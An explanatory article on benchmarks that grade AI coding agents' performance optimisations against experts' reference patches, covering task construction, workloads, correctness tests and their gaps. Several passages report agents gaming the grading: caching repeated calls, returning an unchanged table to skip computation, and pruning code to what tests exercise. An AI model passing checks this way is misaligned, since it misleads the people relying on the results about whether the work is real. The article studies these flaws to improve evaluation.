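# Grading AI code optimisation against an expert's patch

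## Why faster code has no single right answer

Software performance optimisation means changing a program so that it does the same job in less time. In the past two years, researchers have built benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with automatic grading, to measure how well AI agents do this on real software. An agent is a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands over many steps. Each task is based on a change that a human expert made to speed up the same software, and grading compares the running time of the agent's version with that of the expert's.

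In an invented example, a team maintains a library for handling customer records. The team keeps the source files and their full change history in a repository, which is usually hosted on a site such as GitHub. A user complains that a short script, which loads a large customer file and removes duplicate records, takes 12 seconds. The library spends most of that time comparing each record with every other one. A developer rewrites the comparison so that the library looks up each record in an index, and the script now takes 3 seconds. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of edits into the shared repository, and the maintainers accept it. The edits form a patch, a list of lines to remove and add that a program can apply to any copy of the code.

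To turn this episode into a benchmark task, a researcher takes the code from before the pull request as the base program. The user's script becomes the workload, whose runtime the researcher measures. The developer's edits become the reference patch (also called the "gold", "oracle" or "expert" patch). Speedup is the runtime before a change divided by the runtime after it, so the reference patch has a speedup of 12/3, or 4×. An agent receives the base program and the workload, but not the reference patch, and tries to make the workload run faster. Suppose one agent cuts the runtime to 4 seconds, a speedup of 3×. Another finds that loading the file is slow too, improves both parts, and reaches 2.4 seconds, a speedup of 5×.

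### Fixing a bug and speeding up working code

In a bug-fixing benchmark, tests determine whether the agent has succeeded. The best-known one, *SWE-bench* (2023), consists of 2,294 tasks from popular Python repositories, each built on a pull request that resolved a reported problem. Every task has at least one test that fails before the human fix and passes after it. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) explains that a fix must pass all the tests tied to the defect and all the tests that passed before. A partial repair gets no credit, and every fix that passes gets the same score, however it is written.

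Optimisation, unlike bug fixing, starts with a program that already passes its tests, so an agent that changed nothing would still pass them all. The tests remain necessary because a patch that breaks the program is worthless at any speed, but they do not distinguish a good optimisation from no optimisation. *PerfAgent* (2026), which describes an agent for this kind of work, therefore calls the requirement stricter: the patch must be correct and also improve performance, with a human expert's optimisation as the standard.

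It is also often unclear when code is as fast as it can be. A tiny program may have an obvious limit. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (Shypula, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of adding up the numbers from 1 to N. A loop takes longer as N grows, while the formula N(N+1)/2 takes the same short time for any N, and it is hard to see how to improve on that. A library with a hundred thousand lines presumably has a lowest possible runtime too, but nobody knows how to calculate it. *GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes the possible improvement as unbounded, because someone may always find a bottleneck (a part of the program that holds up the rest) that nobody had looked at before. The file loading in the invented example is such a bottleneck. This makes grading difficult because, as *SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) observes, it is unclear without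 a human reference whether a given piece of code can get any faster.

### Choosing a standard

The simplest rule would pass any correct patch that lowers the runtime. Unfortunately, runtimes fluctuate even when the code does not change. Shypula and colleagues took 500 pairs of programs in which the "slow" and the "fast" version were identical, and timed them on real hardware with a tool designed for precise measurement. The true speedup was exactly 1×. They measured a mean of 1.12×, and the top 5% of pairs showed a speedup of 1.91×. A small safety margin would not have saved the rule, since even the average pair cleared a threshold of 10%. (Their own solution was to run the programs on a simulated processor, where the same program always takes the same time.)

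Even with more accurate timing, the rule would be too weak. In the invented example, a patch that saved one second out of twelve would earn the same credit as one that saved nine. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined the patches that ten publicly listed agents had submitted for each of 450 tasks from two optimisation benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency. At least one agent had produced a correct patch that beat the base program on 449 tasks, and at least one had matched or beaten the reference patch on 384. Taking the best of ten attempts raises both counts, but the comparison with the expert's patch still leaves 66 tasks unsolved, while the comparison with the base program leaves one.

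A higher bar, such as 2× on every task, would misjudge some patches because some programs can be sped up far more than others. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) reports reference speedups that average 2.64× (using an average that gives low values great weight) and run up to about 249,000×. In one task from the data-analysis library pandas, the expert gained 20.5× by avoiding the conversion of data into a slow general-purpose format, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 2.3× with a shortcut that applies only when no values are missing. In another pandas task, which involved turning a column of data into a dictionary, the expert gained 1.38× and GPT-5 mini gained 1.98×. A 2× rule would pass Claude's patch, which reached about a ninth of the expert's speedup, and fail GPT-5 mini's, which beat the expert's.

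A grader could also ignore speed and check whether the agent made the same change as the expert. In *CppPerf* (2026), a collection of 347 performance patches from C++ projects, the agent OpenHands produced a semantic match for the expert's change in only 13.5% of cases. This measures how often an agent arrives at a particular developer's idea, but requiring a match would reject good patches. GPT-5 mini's dictionary patch, for example, converts the data differently from the expert's and is faster. Chen and colleagues say the reference patch is "not an imitation target" and accept a different strategy if it reaches a similar speed.

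The newer benchmarks instead keep the expert's runtime as the target and disregard how the expert achieved it. The reference patch shows that an improvement of at least this size was possible on this program. The target is more demanding where the expert found more to gain, and the agent may use any legitimate method to reach it. Ma and colleagues describe the resulting criteria as "open-ended but precise". In the invented example the target is 3 seconds, so the agent at 4 seconds misses it and the agent at 2.4 seconds beats it.

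The target is still only what one developer achieved on one occasion. Three seconds became the standard for the customer file because the developer didn't change the loading step, and a more thorough developer would have set a harder target.

### Earlier benchmarks of functions and kernels

Researchers tried several standards for grading the speed of machine-written code before they turned to whole repositories. PIE, a dataset from Shypula and colleagues, contains C++ programs from programming competitions. Each of its 978 test items pairs a slower program with a faster one by the same person. The main measure is speedup over the slower program, with human speedups reported for comparison.

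Two benchmarks from 2024 draw on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. *Mercury* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,889 Python tasks with past human solutions, and scores a model's program by where its runtime falls between the slowest and the fastest of those solutions. The paper opens with a sorting exercise for which two programs pass every test, one in 5,714 milliseconds and the other in 121. *EffiBench* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 problems and compares each generated program with a single highly rated human solution. On average, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long as the human ones. These benchmarks made comparisons with an expert's runtime before the repository benchmarks did, though the expert had written only a few lines to solve a self-contained puzzle.

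In *KernelBench*, Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025) set models 250 tasks in writing GPU kernels, the small routines that carry out calculations on graphics processors. A model's kernel has to give the right output and run faster, by an adjustable factor, than the same calculation in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. They didn't include expert kernels because they expected people to use the benchmark on many kinds of hardware. Results do vary with hardware. On one group of tasks, kernels from the model DeepSeek R1 beat PyTorch in 36% of cases on one graphics processor and in 47% on another.

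### Three benchmarks built on whole repositories

All these tasks fit into a short program or a single model definition. In a large library, the slow step may be several files away from the function the user calls, so an agent has to find the problem before it can fix it. The three main repository-level benchmarks all take their tasks from past changes to open-source projects, but differ in what the agent receives and what the graders time.

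GSO (Global Software Optimization) has 102 tasks from 10 codebases. About 60% of the tasks require changes in languages other than Python, such as C or Rust, and the median reference patch changes 108 lines. The agent receives the code, instructions for building it and one performance test, a script that exercises the slow operation. Shetty and colleagues grade each task as a pass or a fail against the expert's performance, using further tests that the agent has not seen.

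SWE-Perf (He et al.) has 140 tasks from 9 repositories. It gives the agent a list of target functions to narrow the search, because a large repository offers too many places to look and running a full test suite can take over an hour. It times patches with the projects' own unit tests, which are short checks that developers wrote to verify behaviour. A patch's score is the percentage of runtime it reliably removes, with the expert's percentage as a reference.

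SWE-fficiency is the largest, with 498 tasks from 9 Python libraries for science and data analysis. The agent receives the repository and one slow workload, and has to work out which code to change and which existing tests to run. Ma and colleagues wrote the workloads by hand and kept them separate from the correctness tests. They score each task by the speedup ratio (SR), which is the agent's speedup divided by the speedup from the expert's reference patch, so an SR of 1 means the agent matched the expert.

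In the newer *SWE-Opt*, Sarıkayak, Ghonim and colleagues (2026) still grade against the expert's patch, but their 102 tasks measure memory use as well as runtime, over a range of inputs. They object that testing on a single workload, as SWE-fficiency does, cannot show whether a patch also helps on other inputs.

### From patch to score

A submission goes through much the same stages in all three benchmarks. The agent first works on the base program inside a container, a sealed-off copy of the software environment. GSO and SWE-fficiency give it up to three hours per task, and it can edit, rebuild and time the code any number of times within that limit. The benchmarks grade only the patch it leaves at the end.

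The harness, the software that does the grading, then applies this patch to the base program. If the patch does not fit the files, the attempt fails. The harness next runs the correctness tests, and a patch that fails a required test gets no credit for speed. If it passes, the harness runs the workload repeatedly, because a single measurement could mislead, and compares the runtime with that of the base program and, in GSO and SWE-fficiency, that of the reference patch on the same kind of machine.

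For SWE-Perf, He and colleagues ran OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. About 88% of the patches applied and 78% passed the tests. The average reduction in runtime was 2.26%, compared with 10.85% for the experts' patches.

The last step turns the times into a score. The agent that cut the time for the customer file to 4 seconds would fail under GSO, which by default requires 95% of the expert's performance, and would get an SR of 0.75 under SWE-fficiency. If its patch had broken a test, it would still fail under GSO, while SWE-fficiency would score the program as if it still took 12 seconds and give an SR of 0.25. Each benchmark then combines its task results into one number for the agent. GSO uses the share of tasks passed, SWE-Perf uses the average runtime reduction, and SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean of the ratios, an average that a few very low values can reduce sharply.

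## How an expert's change becomes the target

In all three benchmarks, the "expert" is whoever wrote the reference patch, a change that is now part of the project's official code. Nobody tested these programmers' skill. Shetty and colleagues, who built GSO, and Ma and colleagues, who built SWE-fficiency, both report that they collected no information about the programmers.

In SWE-fficiency, a patch counts as expert work because it passed review. Every task comes from a merged pull request, which the project's maintainers had read and accepted. Ma and colleagues treat this acceptance as "implicit validation" that the optimisation was sound and worth having, and they did not ask maintainers to assess it again. That seems reasonable for libraries as heavily used as numpy and pandas. But maintainers decide whether a change improves the library, and a change can do that without being the fastest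 one available. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes GSO's target more modestly as "what the programmer had come up with". On many tasks, an agent has since written a faster version.

The target also depends on the workload. In the invented example, the developer's index saves more time when there are more customer records. With only fifty customers, both versions would finish almost instantly and the patch would look worthless. To build a task, researchers therefore need both a change that made the software faster and a script that runs measurably faster with that change.

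### SWE-fficiency: workloads written by hand

Ma and colleagues began with 96,457 merged pull requests from nine Python libraries, collected up to 12 March 2025. They chose libraries for science and data analysis because their developers care about speed. Web frameworks such as Django and Flask, which appear in SWE-bench, had very few pull requests that mentioned performance.

They then searched the descriptions for words such as "faster", "speedup" and "cache", and discarded every pull request that changed the project's tests, because new tests usually mean new behaviour and the aim was to find changes that affected only speed. (SWE-bench requires new tests, so the two benchmarks have no tasks in common.) These steps left 9,257 pull requests, from which a further check removed those that altered only comments or documentation. Unfortunately, the rule about tests also excludes optimisations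 by careful developers who added a test with their change.

The researchers then had to get the old software running. For each pull request, they built a container with the right versions of the packages the library needed, ran the library's tests, and recorded which lines each test executed. They kept a pull request only if at least one existing test exercised the code it changed, which left 1,041. Much of the loss was presumably unrelated to the quality of the optimisations, because old software is often hard to install.

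Two of the researchers then wrote a workload for each of the 1,041 pull requests. They read the description, edits and discussion to find out what the developer wanted to speed up, and used the developer's own timing script where there was one. One pandas pull request includes a short script that groups a million random strings and counts the members of each group. The developer reported that its running time fell from 1.21 seconds to 15.1 milliseconds, a speedup of about 80×. Other developers used different timing tools and layouts, which made the scripts hard to extract automatically. The two annotators agreed on a standard using five shared examples and checked each other's work. The work took about 200 hours, or roughly 12 minutes for each pull request.

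Finally, they ran each workload before and after the expert's edits. A task survived if

mean runtime before − mean runtime after > 2 × standard deviation of the runtimes after

where the standard deviation measures how widely repeated timings scatter. Suppose the customer script takes 3 seconds after the patch, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. The patch then has to save more than 0.2 seconds, and it saved nine. The rule asks for a gain that stands out from the noise and sets no minimum speedup, so an improvement of a few percent can qualify if the timings are steady enough. They also ran the correctness tests ten times to weed out tests that pass or fail at random. The final set contains 498 tasks, which is less than half of the annotated pull requests and about 0.5% of the original pool.

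### GSO: tests written by a model

Shetty and colleagues searched through commits, the saved changes that make up a repository's history. A language model, helped by simple rules about code changes, picks out the commits that look like performance work. For each one, the pipeline gathers the affected files, the commit message and any linked discussion. According to the instructions for their software, it also identifies the high-level functions through which a user would reach the changed code.

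The model then writes performance tests for those functions. Each test prepares some data, times an operation on it, and checks the output against a stored result. One test of text replacement in numpy downloads *Pride and Prejudice*, adds 1,000 random strings, and replaces several common words throughout. The pipeline runs each test on the code just before and just after the commit. The outputs must match, and the later version must be clearly faster on several tests. Chen and colleagues give the threshold as a speedup of at least 1.2× on each selected test, or 1.1× for tasks with few tests.

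This procedure works even if the model often writes poor tests, because running the tests reveals which ones show no gain. Still, giving the model information about the commit raised the share of commits that survived this stage from 32.5% to 43.3%.

People made the final selection, looking for variety and difficulty. They judged these by the number of lines, files and functions the expert had changed, the programming languages involved, and the size of the speedup. They also let a few models attempt some early candidates, and found that the models could match certain experts' commits simply by storing the result of a function call and returning it the next time. This worked because some tests called the same function repeatedly with the same arguments. Shetty and colleagues moved the repetition outside the test scripts. Where tests covered too narrow a range of inputs, they added more varied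 ones or dropped the task. The 102 remaining tasks are therefore harder than a random sample of successful optimisations would be.

### SWE-Perf: unit tests as workloads

For SWE-Perf, He and colleagues timed the repositories' existing unit tests instead of writing workloads. They collected 102,241 pull requests from the 12 repositories used in SWE-bench and kept 19,797, mainly by requiring that the pull request resolve a reported issue. They then tried to run every unit test in the versions before and after each change, three times per version, and recorded how long each test took. This was slow, since a version of the library xarray has over 220,000 tests on average. They obtained timings from before and after the change for 4,413 pull requests.

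A unit test could serve as a workload if it passed both before and after the expert's change, executed the changed code, and ran in at least 30% less time afterwards. This left 1,696 candidates. The qualifying tests were timed again, with a warm-up and 20 repetitions, and kept if they showed a statistically reliable gain of more than 5%. The final set had 140 tasks.

The advantage of this approach is that nobody has to guess what the developer meant to speed up. However, Sarıkayak and colleagues object that the projects' developers never designed these tests to reveal differences in speed. Developers generally keep unit tests short so that they can run them often, and the tests in SWE-Perf took an average of 0.28 seconds before the expert's change. In a test that short, fixed overhead such as preparing the data can easily hide an improvement in the code that follows.

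Another problem is that the expert's gain can be small. Every test that reached the last stage had already shown a reduction of 30% or more, yet the paper reports an average expert gain of 10.9% in the finished benchmark. Some of the difference arises because the benchmark reports the smallest gain that the data reliably support, and some is probably luck. If researchers time a very large number of tests three times each and keep those with the biggest apparent gains, many of the selected tests will have happened to run slowly before the change or quickly after it. Twenty careful repetitions should remove most of these, but the remaining targets can still be small. When Chen and colleagues ran the reference patches again on several types of machine, the median reduction in runtime was 0.03% for SWE-Perf, compared with 54% for GSO and 56% for SWE-fficiency. They suggest this is likely because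 SWE-Perf reuses unit tests and has a low threshold of 5%.

### Manual and model-written workloads compared

GSO has a model write its workloads, a job that took Ma and colleagues 200 hours by hand for SWE-fficiency. To test how well a model does this, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the expert's edits and the original source files for each of their tasks, along with instructions similar to those they had followed themselves. They then measured the speedup from the expert's patch on both the model's workload and their own. The manual workload showed the larger speedup in 76% of cases, and 47% of the model's workloads showed no significant speedup.

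Ma and colleagues call this a lower bound on what models can do, partly because Gemini 2.5 Flash was a medium-strength model and they expect better ones to narrow the gap. The model also never saw the pull request's description or discussion, where developers often post a script that demonstrates their change, while the human annotators did. The researchers withheld this material to test whether the code alone was enough, but the comparison therefore partly reflects the annotators' access to the developer's explanation.

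There is a further difficulty, which I think is at least as serious as the other two.

The comparison covers the finished benchmark, and a task entered the benchmark only if its manual workload showed a significant gain. More than half of the 1,041 annotated pull requests failed at that last stage, some of them presumably because the manual workload showed too little gain. The model's workloads were not selected this way, so there is no figure for the manual workloads that can fairly be compared with the 47%. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that this model can't dependably produce workloads in a single attempt from code alone. GSO's pipeline does not depend on single attempts, and it supplies the surrounding discussion as well as the code.

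Developers' own benchmarks are a third source. *FormulaCode* (2026), another benchmark of optimisation in large codebases, builds on a tool called Airspeed Velocity. A project's developers write a setup routine and a set of functions to time, and the tool can run them on every commit in the project's history. These workloads were designed to measure speed, but they exist only where developers have written them.

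### How large the reference patches and speedups are

The three pipelines produce different targets. The table combines figures from the benchmarks' own papers with median speedups from *PerfAgent*, which cover all of GSO but only a 100-task subset of SWE-fficiency.

| | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-Perf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean lines changed | 231.5 | 49.1 | 131.1 |
| Most lines changed | 1,477 | 2,445 | 1,967 |
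| Typical expert gain | 2.43× (median) | 3.57× (median, subset) | 10.9% less runtime (mean) |

A few very large patches raise the means. The median is 108 lines in GSO and, according to *PerfAgent*, 20 in the SWE-fficiency subset. The experts in that subset gained more speed with far fewer edits. Programming language may explain some of the difference in length, since far fewer of the subset's reference patches (12%) change non-Python code than in GSO.

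Ma and colleagues found that agents' results on SWE-fficiency hardly changed with the length of the expert's patch, but got worse as the expert's speedup increased. A 20-line patch that gives a 50× speedup can be a difficult target if the agent has to work out which 20 lines to change.

### Awkward cases

A modest speedup is hard to interpret. In one task from the plotting library matplotlib, the expert made a rotation 1.9× faster by calculating with individual numbers, because numpy's array operations carry too much overhead for a table of nine values. There may have been little room for further improvement, or the developer may have been satisfied and moved on, and the runtime doesn't show which. In a GSO task from the image library Pillow, the second explanation looks right. The expert had added only a simple check to the code that counts the frames in an image file, and Shetty and colleagues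 judged an agent's redesign to be fundamentally better.

Other reference patches do more than optimise. In one GSO task, on sorting in pandas, the expert reorganised helper functions shared by several sorting operations, made their interfaces consistent and fixed type annotations. Shetty and colleagues acknowledge that commits may also contain formatting, documentation and minor restructuring. An agent need not reproduce any of this, so the length of such a patch overstates how much editing the speedup required.

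The expert behind a SWE-Perf reference patch may not have been trying to optimise the code. SWE-Perf selects pull requests by their measured effect on runtime, and none of the steps it describes checks what the developer intended. A bug fix that happened to remove some unnecessary work could therefore become a reference patch. The improvement would be real, but it would be little evidence of how fast an expert could make that code by trying.

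An expert may also have given up speed deliberately. Suppose the developer in the invented example knew that a C version would take 2 seconds, but chose a 3-second Python version because colleagues could maintain it more easily. The target would still be 3 seconds, so an agent that submitted the C version would beat the expert with an idea the expert had rejected. Shetty and colleagues list maintainability and memory use among the qualities their measure leaves out.

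Some optimisations speed up code for some users and slow it down for others. Ma and colleagues describe a numpy change that made operations on small arrays faster but added overhead for large ones, and a pandas change that fixed a slowdown on long tables but made short ones slower. The maintainers accepted both because the cases that got faster mattered more in practice. Ma and colleagues use these examples to defend tasks with a single workload. The examples do show that experts often optimise for particular uses, but also that an expert's speedup can shrink or become a slowdown on a different input.

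### What selecting successful changes does to the target

All three pipelines keep only changes that worked, so attempts that produced no gain or that maintainers rejected never become tasks. This makes the work easier in one respect, because the agent only receives code that somebody has already sped up. An engineer might spend a week on a program and find nothing worth changing. Chen and colleagues add that the benchmarks often point the agent towards the slow operation, whereas engineers usually have to find it from measurements of a running system.

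The same selection raises the speed that the agent has to reach. A reference patch is an expert's successful attempt, and GSO's curators favoured substantial ones, so matching it is harder than matching the same developer's average attempt. The workload also suits the expert's change, because the people or model that wrote the workload could see that change. An agent that finds an equally valuable improvement elsewhere in the library gets no credit unless the workload uses it.

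Review by maintainers can also lower the target, because they may reject a very fast patch that is too complicated to maintain, and a developer who expects this will not write one. The targets therefore tend to give a larger speedup than the average optimisation but a smaller one than the fastest possible code. The gap between the targets and the fastest possible code matters more as agents improve, and Chen and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may need stronger reference targets to tell good agents apart. Merged changes may not include enough targets of this kind. A benchmark could instead use the fastest correct patch from any source, including earlier agents, but its scores would no longer compare an agent with a human expert.

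## What a solution must preserve to count as valid

An optimisation task uses a workload to define what must get faster and correctness tests to define what must stay the same, so it can leave the method open and still have a definite result. In the invented example, an agent may index the customer records, rewrite the loader in C, or do something the developer never thought of, as long as the script still produces the same list of customers.

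"The same list" needs a careful definition. Suppose two records share a customer number but have different phone numbers. The old code kept whichever record came first in the file, and a faster version keeps the last. Both remove the same number of duplicates, so a test that counts the remaining records would pass even though some customers now have a different phone number. A faster version might also return the records in a new order, which would matter to only some users.

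### Functional equivalence and passing tests

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same outputs, raise the same errors and have the same effects on files and data for every input they are meant to accept. GSO and SWE-fficiency both prompt the agent to keep the repository "functionally equivalent to the original", and SWE-fficiency's prompt also requires that tests which passed before still pass.

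Tests can't prove that two programs are equivalent, because the customer script accepts an unlimited number of files and each test tries only one. If a sound test fails, the programs differ, but a pass shows only that they agree on the parts of the output that the test checks for that file. An agent can therefore pass every test with a program that isn't equivalent to the original.

The strict definition also rules out changes that most users would welcome. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Splitting a long sum between several processors changes the order, so the new program is not strictly equivalent to the old one. People who write tests for numerical code usually allow a small tolerance for this reason.

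In practice, then, a valid solution is one that passes the tests the benchmark's designers chose, and the three benchmarks chose very different ones.

### What the agent sees

| | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-Perf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent receives | One performance test | The timed workload | Names of target functions |
| Agent does not receive | The other performance tests | The list of correctness tests used in grading | The unit tests used in grading |
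| Correctness check | Compares outputs with stored results | Runs existing unit tests that exercise the code the expert changed | Runs the same unit tests that measure speed |

GSO's prompt instructs the agent not to "overoptimize for just the specific inputs" in the test it sees. The hidden tests partly enforce this by calling the same operation with other data, and the harness uses them to check both outputs and speed. Sarıkayak and colleagues say these tests cover a range of input patterns for the code being tested.

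Ma and colleagues object that GSO makes one part of the job too easy by supplying a script that verifies equivalence. An engineer optimising an unfamiliar library rarely has such a script and must find out which of the project's own tests would reveal a mistake. The researchers designed SWE-fficiency to test this skill. The agent gets the workload, a command for rebuilding the library and a command for running any test file, with a warning that the full test suite may take a long time. It may not edit the workload function.

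Unlike GSO's hidden tests, the tests in SWE-fficiency were all in the repository before the expert's change. The agent can read and run them all if it finds them, but it isn't told which ones will be used to check its patch.

The SWE-Perf task, defined by He and colleagues, has two versions. In the file-level version, the model receives the functions that the expert edited (7.6 on average) and the files that contain them. In the repository-level version, an agent is told which functions the unit tests call directly (30.1 on average) and must find out whether the slow code is in those functions or in others that they call.

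In SWE-Perf, He and colleagues withhold the unit tests to prevent "functional pruning", in which a model cuts the code down to whatever the test exercises. A function that handles ten file formats could become very fast by handling only the one in the test. The precaution is probably incomplete. A test qualified only if it passed before the expert's change, so it was already in the repository, where an agent that searches may find it.

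### Output comparisons in GSO

A GSO test times a run of the code and compares that run's result with one stored from a reference version. If the two differ, an assertion (a line of code that stops the program when a condition is false) makes the test fail.

How much this proves depends on which parts of the result the test stores. Shetty and colleagues published one test in full, the numpy test that replaces words in *Pride and Prejudice*. It shuffles the strings, replaces words in three rounds, and stores the shape of the resulting array and its first five entries. The comparison covers only these, so a patch could corrupt every string from the sixth onwards and still pass. The shuffle uses a fixed seed, so the same five strings come first every time.

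The test also never checks a replacement that changes a string's length, since all three put a word into capitals ("the" becomes "THE"). Numpy stores text in slots of fixed width, so a longer replacement may not fit. On a GSO task about the same numpy function, OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a patch that joined all the strings together, replaced the words in one operation and split the result up again. It put the new strings back into slots of the old width, which cut off any that had grown. The published test could not have revealed this error. Shetty and colleagues report that their tests did catch it, so at least one other test must have included a longer replacement.

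The checks vary from task to task. According to Shetty and colleagues' summaries, a test that blends semi-transparent images requires every pixel to match. A test that shrinks images checks only the results' dimensions, so a blank picture of the correct size would pass. A test of writing data in the web library Tornado counts the bytes written.

Weak checks still catch some serious faults. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrote the image-shrinking code to process eight pixels at once, and the new code read memory beyond the edge of the image. The program crashed during one of the tests, and a crash counts as a failure whatever the test compares.

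A correct patch can fail an equivalence check. When Chen and colleagues re-ran the reference patches on several types of machine, one of GSO's failed its check. Maintainers had accepted that patch into the project, so the problem may lie in the test or the machine.

GSO's tests for a task all call the operation that the expert sped up, so they also do not check for damage elsewhere in the code. GSO does not run the project's own test suite. If an agent speeds up text replacement by changing a helper function that sorting also uses, and this breaks sorting, the GSO tests for that task will probably still pass.

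### How SWE-fficiency selects its tests

SWE-fficiency measures speed and correctness separately. Its workloads run an operation and normally discard the result, so a patch that returns wrong results can still get an excellent time.

Ma and colleagues give an example from pandas, where a user can split a table into groups, apply a function to each group and combine the results. With a table of sales, this could give the average sale in each country. They saw agents make the operation faster by returning the original table unchanged, so a user who asked for one average per country would get back the full list of sales. The workload would still run without errors, and very quickly, because the library would skip the computation. A GSO test that compared only the shape of the result would probably fail such a patch. In SWE-fficiency, the separate correctness tests have to catch it.

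Ma and colleagues chose these tests from each project's existing suite. They call a test a covering test if it runs code that the expert's patch changed, and they found such tests in several steps.

1. They extracted the changed lines from the expert's patch. Where the expert had only deleted lines, they used the lines on either side of the gap.
2. They ran the full suite with a coverage tool, which records the lines of source code that each test executes.
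3. They traced the functions and classes that each test file refers to, and the code that these refer to in turn. This finds tests that reach the changed code through a wrapper or through compiled code, where the coverage tool may see nothing.
4. They discarded lines that run merely because Python loads a file, such as import statements and the first line of a function definition. Otherwise almost any test that loaded the file would seem to exercise the function.
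5. They kept each test whose remaining code overlapped with the expert's changes.

The median task has 7,723 covering tests. More than 90% of tasks have over 100, and about 74% have over 1,000. Even a patch of a few lines can have this many because much of a library's code calls the same central functions. SWE-Perf checks correctness using only the tests that the expert's change made faster, an average of 8.1 per task, so a patch that passes there has usually met a much weaker requirement.

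In SWE-fficiency, an agent's patch must pass the covering tests that passed after the expert's patch. If the expert's patch broke a test, the agent's patch does not have to pass it. The expert's patch therefore helps define which behaviour counts as correct, as well as how fast the program should be.

### When the agent changes different code

Ma and colleagues chose the tests by looking at the code the expert changed. The benchmark lets the agent choose how to optimise the code, so the agent may change other parts, which those tests may not cover.

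In the invented example, the developer edited only the code that compares customer records, so the covering tests are the ones that run that code. Suppose an agent also rewrites the loader, and the new loader garbles names with accents. The project may well have a test that loads a file of accented names and checks them, but if that test never removes duplicates, it never runs the comparison and is not a covering test. The agent's patch would then count as valid, even though the project's own tests could have shown that it was broken.

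Agents often change different code from the expert. Ma and colleagues studied patches from five combinations of model and agent software, including only patches that passed the tests and made the workload faster. Over 68% of the expert's saving in runtime came from functions that the agents had not edited. Depending on the agent, 37% to 48% came from files in which the agent had made no significant improvement. So even among accepted patches, the agents probably did much of their work in places that the selection did not specifically target.

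Ma and colleagues defend their selection of tests by pointing out that a fault in an optimisation can only show up when the changed code runs, so a test that never runs that code cannot detect it. Including such a test would slow grading and add a risk of failure for an unrelated reason. They conclude that leaving these tests out makes the benchmark practical to use repeatedly without reducing its ability to detect faults.

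This argument is correct for the expert's patch. For an agent's patch, the same reasoning would lead to tests that exercise the code the agent changed, but SWE-fficiency chooses tests that exercise the code the expert changed.

The gap is smaller than it sounds. An agent can only speed up the workload by changing code that the workload uses, and the expert's code is normally part of the same chain of function calls. Many tests that reach the expert's changes will therefore also reach the agent's, especially when there are thousands of tests. The risk is greater for tasks with fewer than 100 covering tests, and for edits to helper functions that the whole library relies on. Ma and colleagues report that some agents replaced numpy's arange, which makes sequences of numbers, with their own version. The workload still ran, but unrelated code that called arange broke.

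Choosing tests based on the agent's edits is feasible. *PerfAgent* uses a tool that records which code each test depends on, and runs only the tests affected by the agent's latest changes. On a 100-task subset of SWE-fficiency, this cut the number of tests by 47% to 98% compared with the full suite. PerfAgent uses these tests to give the agent feedback while it works, but a grader could also run them in addition to the existing tests. Different agents would then face different tests on the same task. An agent that edited more of the library would have more chances to fail, which seems fair because a wider edit can break more.

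Running each project's full test suite on the patches that SWE-fficiency has accepted would be the most direct way to find out how much the present selection of tests misses. This would be slow but would only have to be done once.

### How often patches fail the tests

Ma and colleagues tested 15 models released in 2025, all using the OpenHands agent software. The share of patches that failed the correctness tests ranged from 9% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 45% for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5.2 failed on 11% of tasks, Gemini 3 Pro on 14% and GPT-5 on 18%. For every model, patches that failed the tests outnumbered those that passed but made the program slower. Newer models generally did better, so these figures are a poor guide to the models in use at the end of 2026.

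The failure rate also depends on the agent software. GPT-5 mini failed on 45% of tasks with OpenHands but on 25% with SWE-agent, which had a spending limit of one dollar per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each did slightly worse with SWE-agent, so neither agent system was safer for all models.

Failure rates on GSO have fallen similarly. In Shetty and colleagues' original tests, about 30% of attempts with Claude 4 and 55% with o4-mini did not produce a correct patch. *PerfAgent* reports a failure rate of about 12% for the later GPT-5.1 with OpenHands, and 18% for the same combination on the SWE-fficiency subset. The tests miss some errors, so the true share of patches that break something is presumably higher.

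This seems to be partly because agents test their work too narrowly. *PerfAgent* compares an agent that received only timings between attempts with one that also received the results of the selected tests. On the SWE-fficiency subset, the test results raised the share of correct patches from 80% to 93%. On GSO they raised it from 91% to 96%, but the share of patches that matched the expert's speed fell from 33% to 25%, possibly because the agent switched to smaller, safer changes after seeing ambitious ones fail. When the agent also received a summary of where the program spent its time, 96% of its GSO patches were correct and 44% matched the expert's speed.

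Agents seem able to write a correct patch for nearly all tasks. Each of the 450 tasks in Chen and colleagues' comparison has at least one passing patch. On the 66 tasks where no agent's patch ran as fast as the expert's, about a quarter of the attempts (160 of 660) failed the functional checks.

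## Reaching the expert's speed by another method

An agent can reach the expert's speed without doing what the expert did. In the invented example, suppose the script spends 2 of its 12 seconds loading the file and 10 comparing customer records. The developer's index cuts the comparing to 1 second, so the script takes 3 seconds in total. Each comparison calls a helper function, kept in another file, that tidies the customers' names. An agent leaves the comparisons as they are and rewrites the helper in C, which cuts the comparing to 0.8 seconds and the total to 2.8.

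When an agent matches the expert's result with a different change, GSO, SWE-fficiency and SWE-Perf grade only the result. Shetty and colleagues write that the strictest setting of GSO's pass mark tests whether a patch is "identical to the human commit", but their formula contains only runtimes and a correctness check, so a patch that shares no lines with the expert's can pass at any setting.

### The argument for ignoring the method

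The benchmarks' designers want to leave the method open and still have an exact criterion. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The correctness tests establish that the changed program still does its job.
2. The task asks for nothing except a shorter runtime on the workload.
3. Timing both patches on the same workload and machine shows which is faster.

Conclusion: a grader can tell whether the agent matched the expert without knowing how either patch works.

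The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is only approximately true and becomes less reliable the more the agent's method differs from the expert's.

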